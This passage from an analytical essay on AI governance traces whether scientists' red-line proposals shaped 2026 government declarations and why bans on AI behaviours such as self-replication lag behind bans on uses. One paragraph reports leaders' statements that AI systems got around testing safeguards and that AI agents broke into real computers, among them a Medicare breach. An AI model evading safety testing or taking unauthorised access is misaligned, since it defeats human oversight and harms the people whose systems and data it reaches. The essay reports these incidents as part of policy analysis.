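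Li's proposal became the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Mills reports that it launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, and describes China as courting developing nations. The organisation could help China offer them technology and training, much as Bridgetown participants wanted. But without the United States or any other major Western economy, it can't yet be the international body the Venice signatories wanted.

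China is also not among the published signatories of the September Call or the Paris declaration, so neither of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, has joined the other governments' main texts. Some American developers did sign in Paris.

The two countries have gone further on military AI with each other than with anyone else. In 2024 they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2026 they extended this principle to other major military decisions. These agreements are the closest the two have come to a shared red line, but the November agreement includes no measures that would let either country check what the other is doing.

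### Did the scientists and campaigners influence any of this?

Both sets of texts ask for independent evaluation and an international body, but that doesn't show that one influenced the other. The clearest evidence would be an official text that cites the dialogues or the Global Call. The September Call cites neither, though it welcomes "recently launched initiatives" without naming them.

The Government of the Netherlands text is more informative, because the Paris signatories listed the work they were building on. They named the Seoul commitments, the September Call, a G7 meeting in Evian, a Security Council meeting and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, but not the IDAIS statements or the Global Call. Governments do at least acknowledge influence from one another. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*, a Finnish minister said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded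 the September Call.

The campaign's organisers had good reason to record any official use of their text, but their account of progress, last revised before the autumn declarations, lists no law, resolution or government statement based on it. They do mention a UNESCO network of researchers and civil society groups with a subgroup on red lines, and they report that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* recognised red lines as an emerging governance concept. That recognition is not an independent sign of success, because the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call.

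These demands may still have influenced governments that did not cite them. The organisers say they have engaged diplomats from more than 20 countries. Their workshops included representatives of the EU, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, and six of these eight later appeared on the published lists for the September Call, the Paris declaration or both. But the organisers do not name Finland or Norway, which launched the September Call. Governments already worried about AI would also have been more likely both to attend a workshop and to sign a declaration.

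The dialogues also have personal links to governments. Ong Chen Hui, the Singaporean official who signed the Venice statement, works for a government whose prime minister signed the September Call. The scientists also presented their Beijing proposal to senior Chinese officials. The ideas could have reached governments through these contacts, but the contacts don't show that the ideas changed a decision.

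Some lawmakers signed the Global Call after working on AI legislation. They include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. The Act had become law in 2024, and California's legislature had passed SB 53 before the Call's launch.

Many of the ideas are also older than the dialogues. Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in June 2023, four months before the scientists first met at Ditchley Park. The September Call's proposal for an international institution could have come from him, from academic work or from elsewhere. The dialogues' more distinctive request, that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, would be better evidence of their influence, but none of the autumn texts contains it.

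The incidents of 2026 are a better-supported explanation for the timing. The leaders wrote in the President of the Republic of Finland text that they had recently seen AI systems get around testing safeguards and gain unauthorised access to real systems. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was one of the first signatories. His office had learned of the Medicare breach two days before the text appeared, although it may have agreed to sign earlier. Scientists and campaigners had given governments warnings and proposals for years, but leaders acted after AI agents from well-known companies had broken into real computers.

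### Have the accompanying measures travelled further than the red lines?

Governments took up these demands in the three autumn texts. Leaders from more than 20 countries endorsed testing, independent evaluation and incident sharing, but none of the texts prohibits any AI behaviour or use. The terms of the American Accord that Reuters reported likewise include auditors and safety teams but no red lines.

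All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation is not binding, but the EU later banned some uses of AI by law. Governments have made much less progress with red lines on how AI systems behave, such as the Beijing statement's rule on self-replication, than with these red lines on how people use AI.

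This difference makes sense because a government can ban social scoring by telling public agencies and companies not to do it, but to ban self-replication it would have to define the capability, test for it and perhaps stop a valuable project at a leading company. The autumn measures postpone that decision. A company can welcome an evaluator without knowing what result would end a project, and a government can share incident reports without giving up any control over its industry.

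Diplomats may also find it easier to start with evaluation and add prohibitions later, once they have agreed on how to measure the capabilities. The ozone treaties developed in a similar order, from general cooperation to precise limits. The September Call would allow this, because states would meet when a model crossed a capability threshold and could then agree on a limit. But by then somebody would already have built the model, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted testable red lines before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one.
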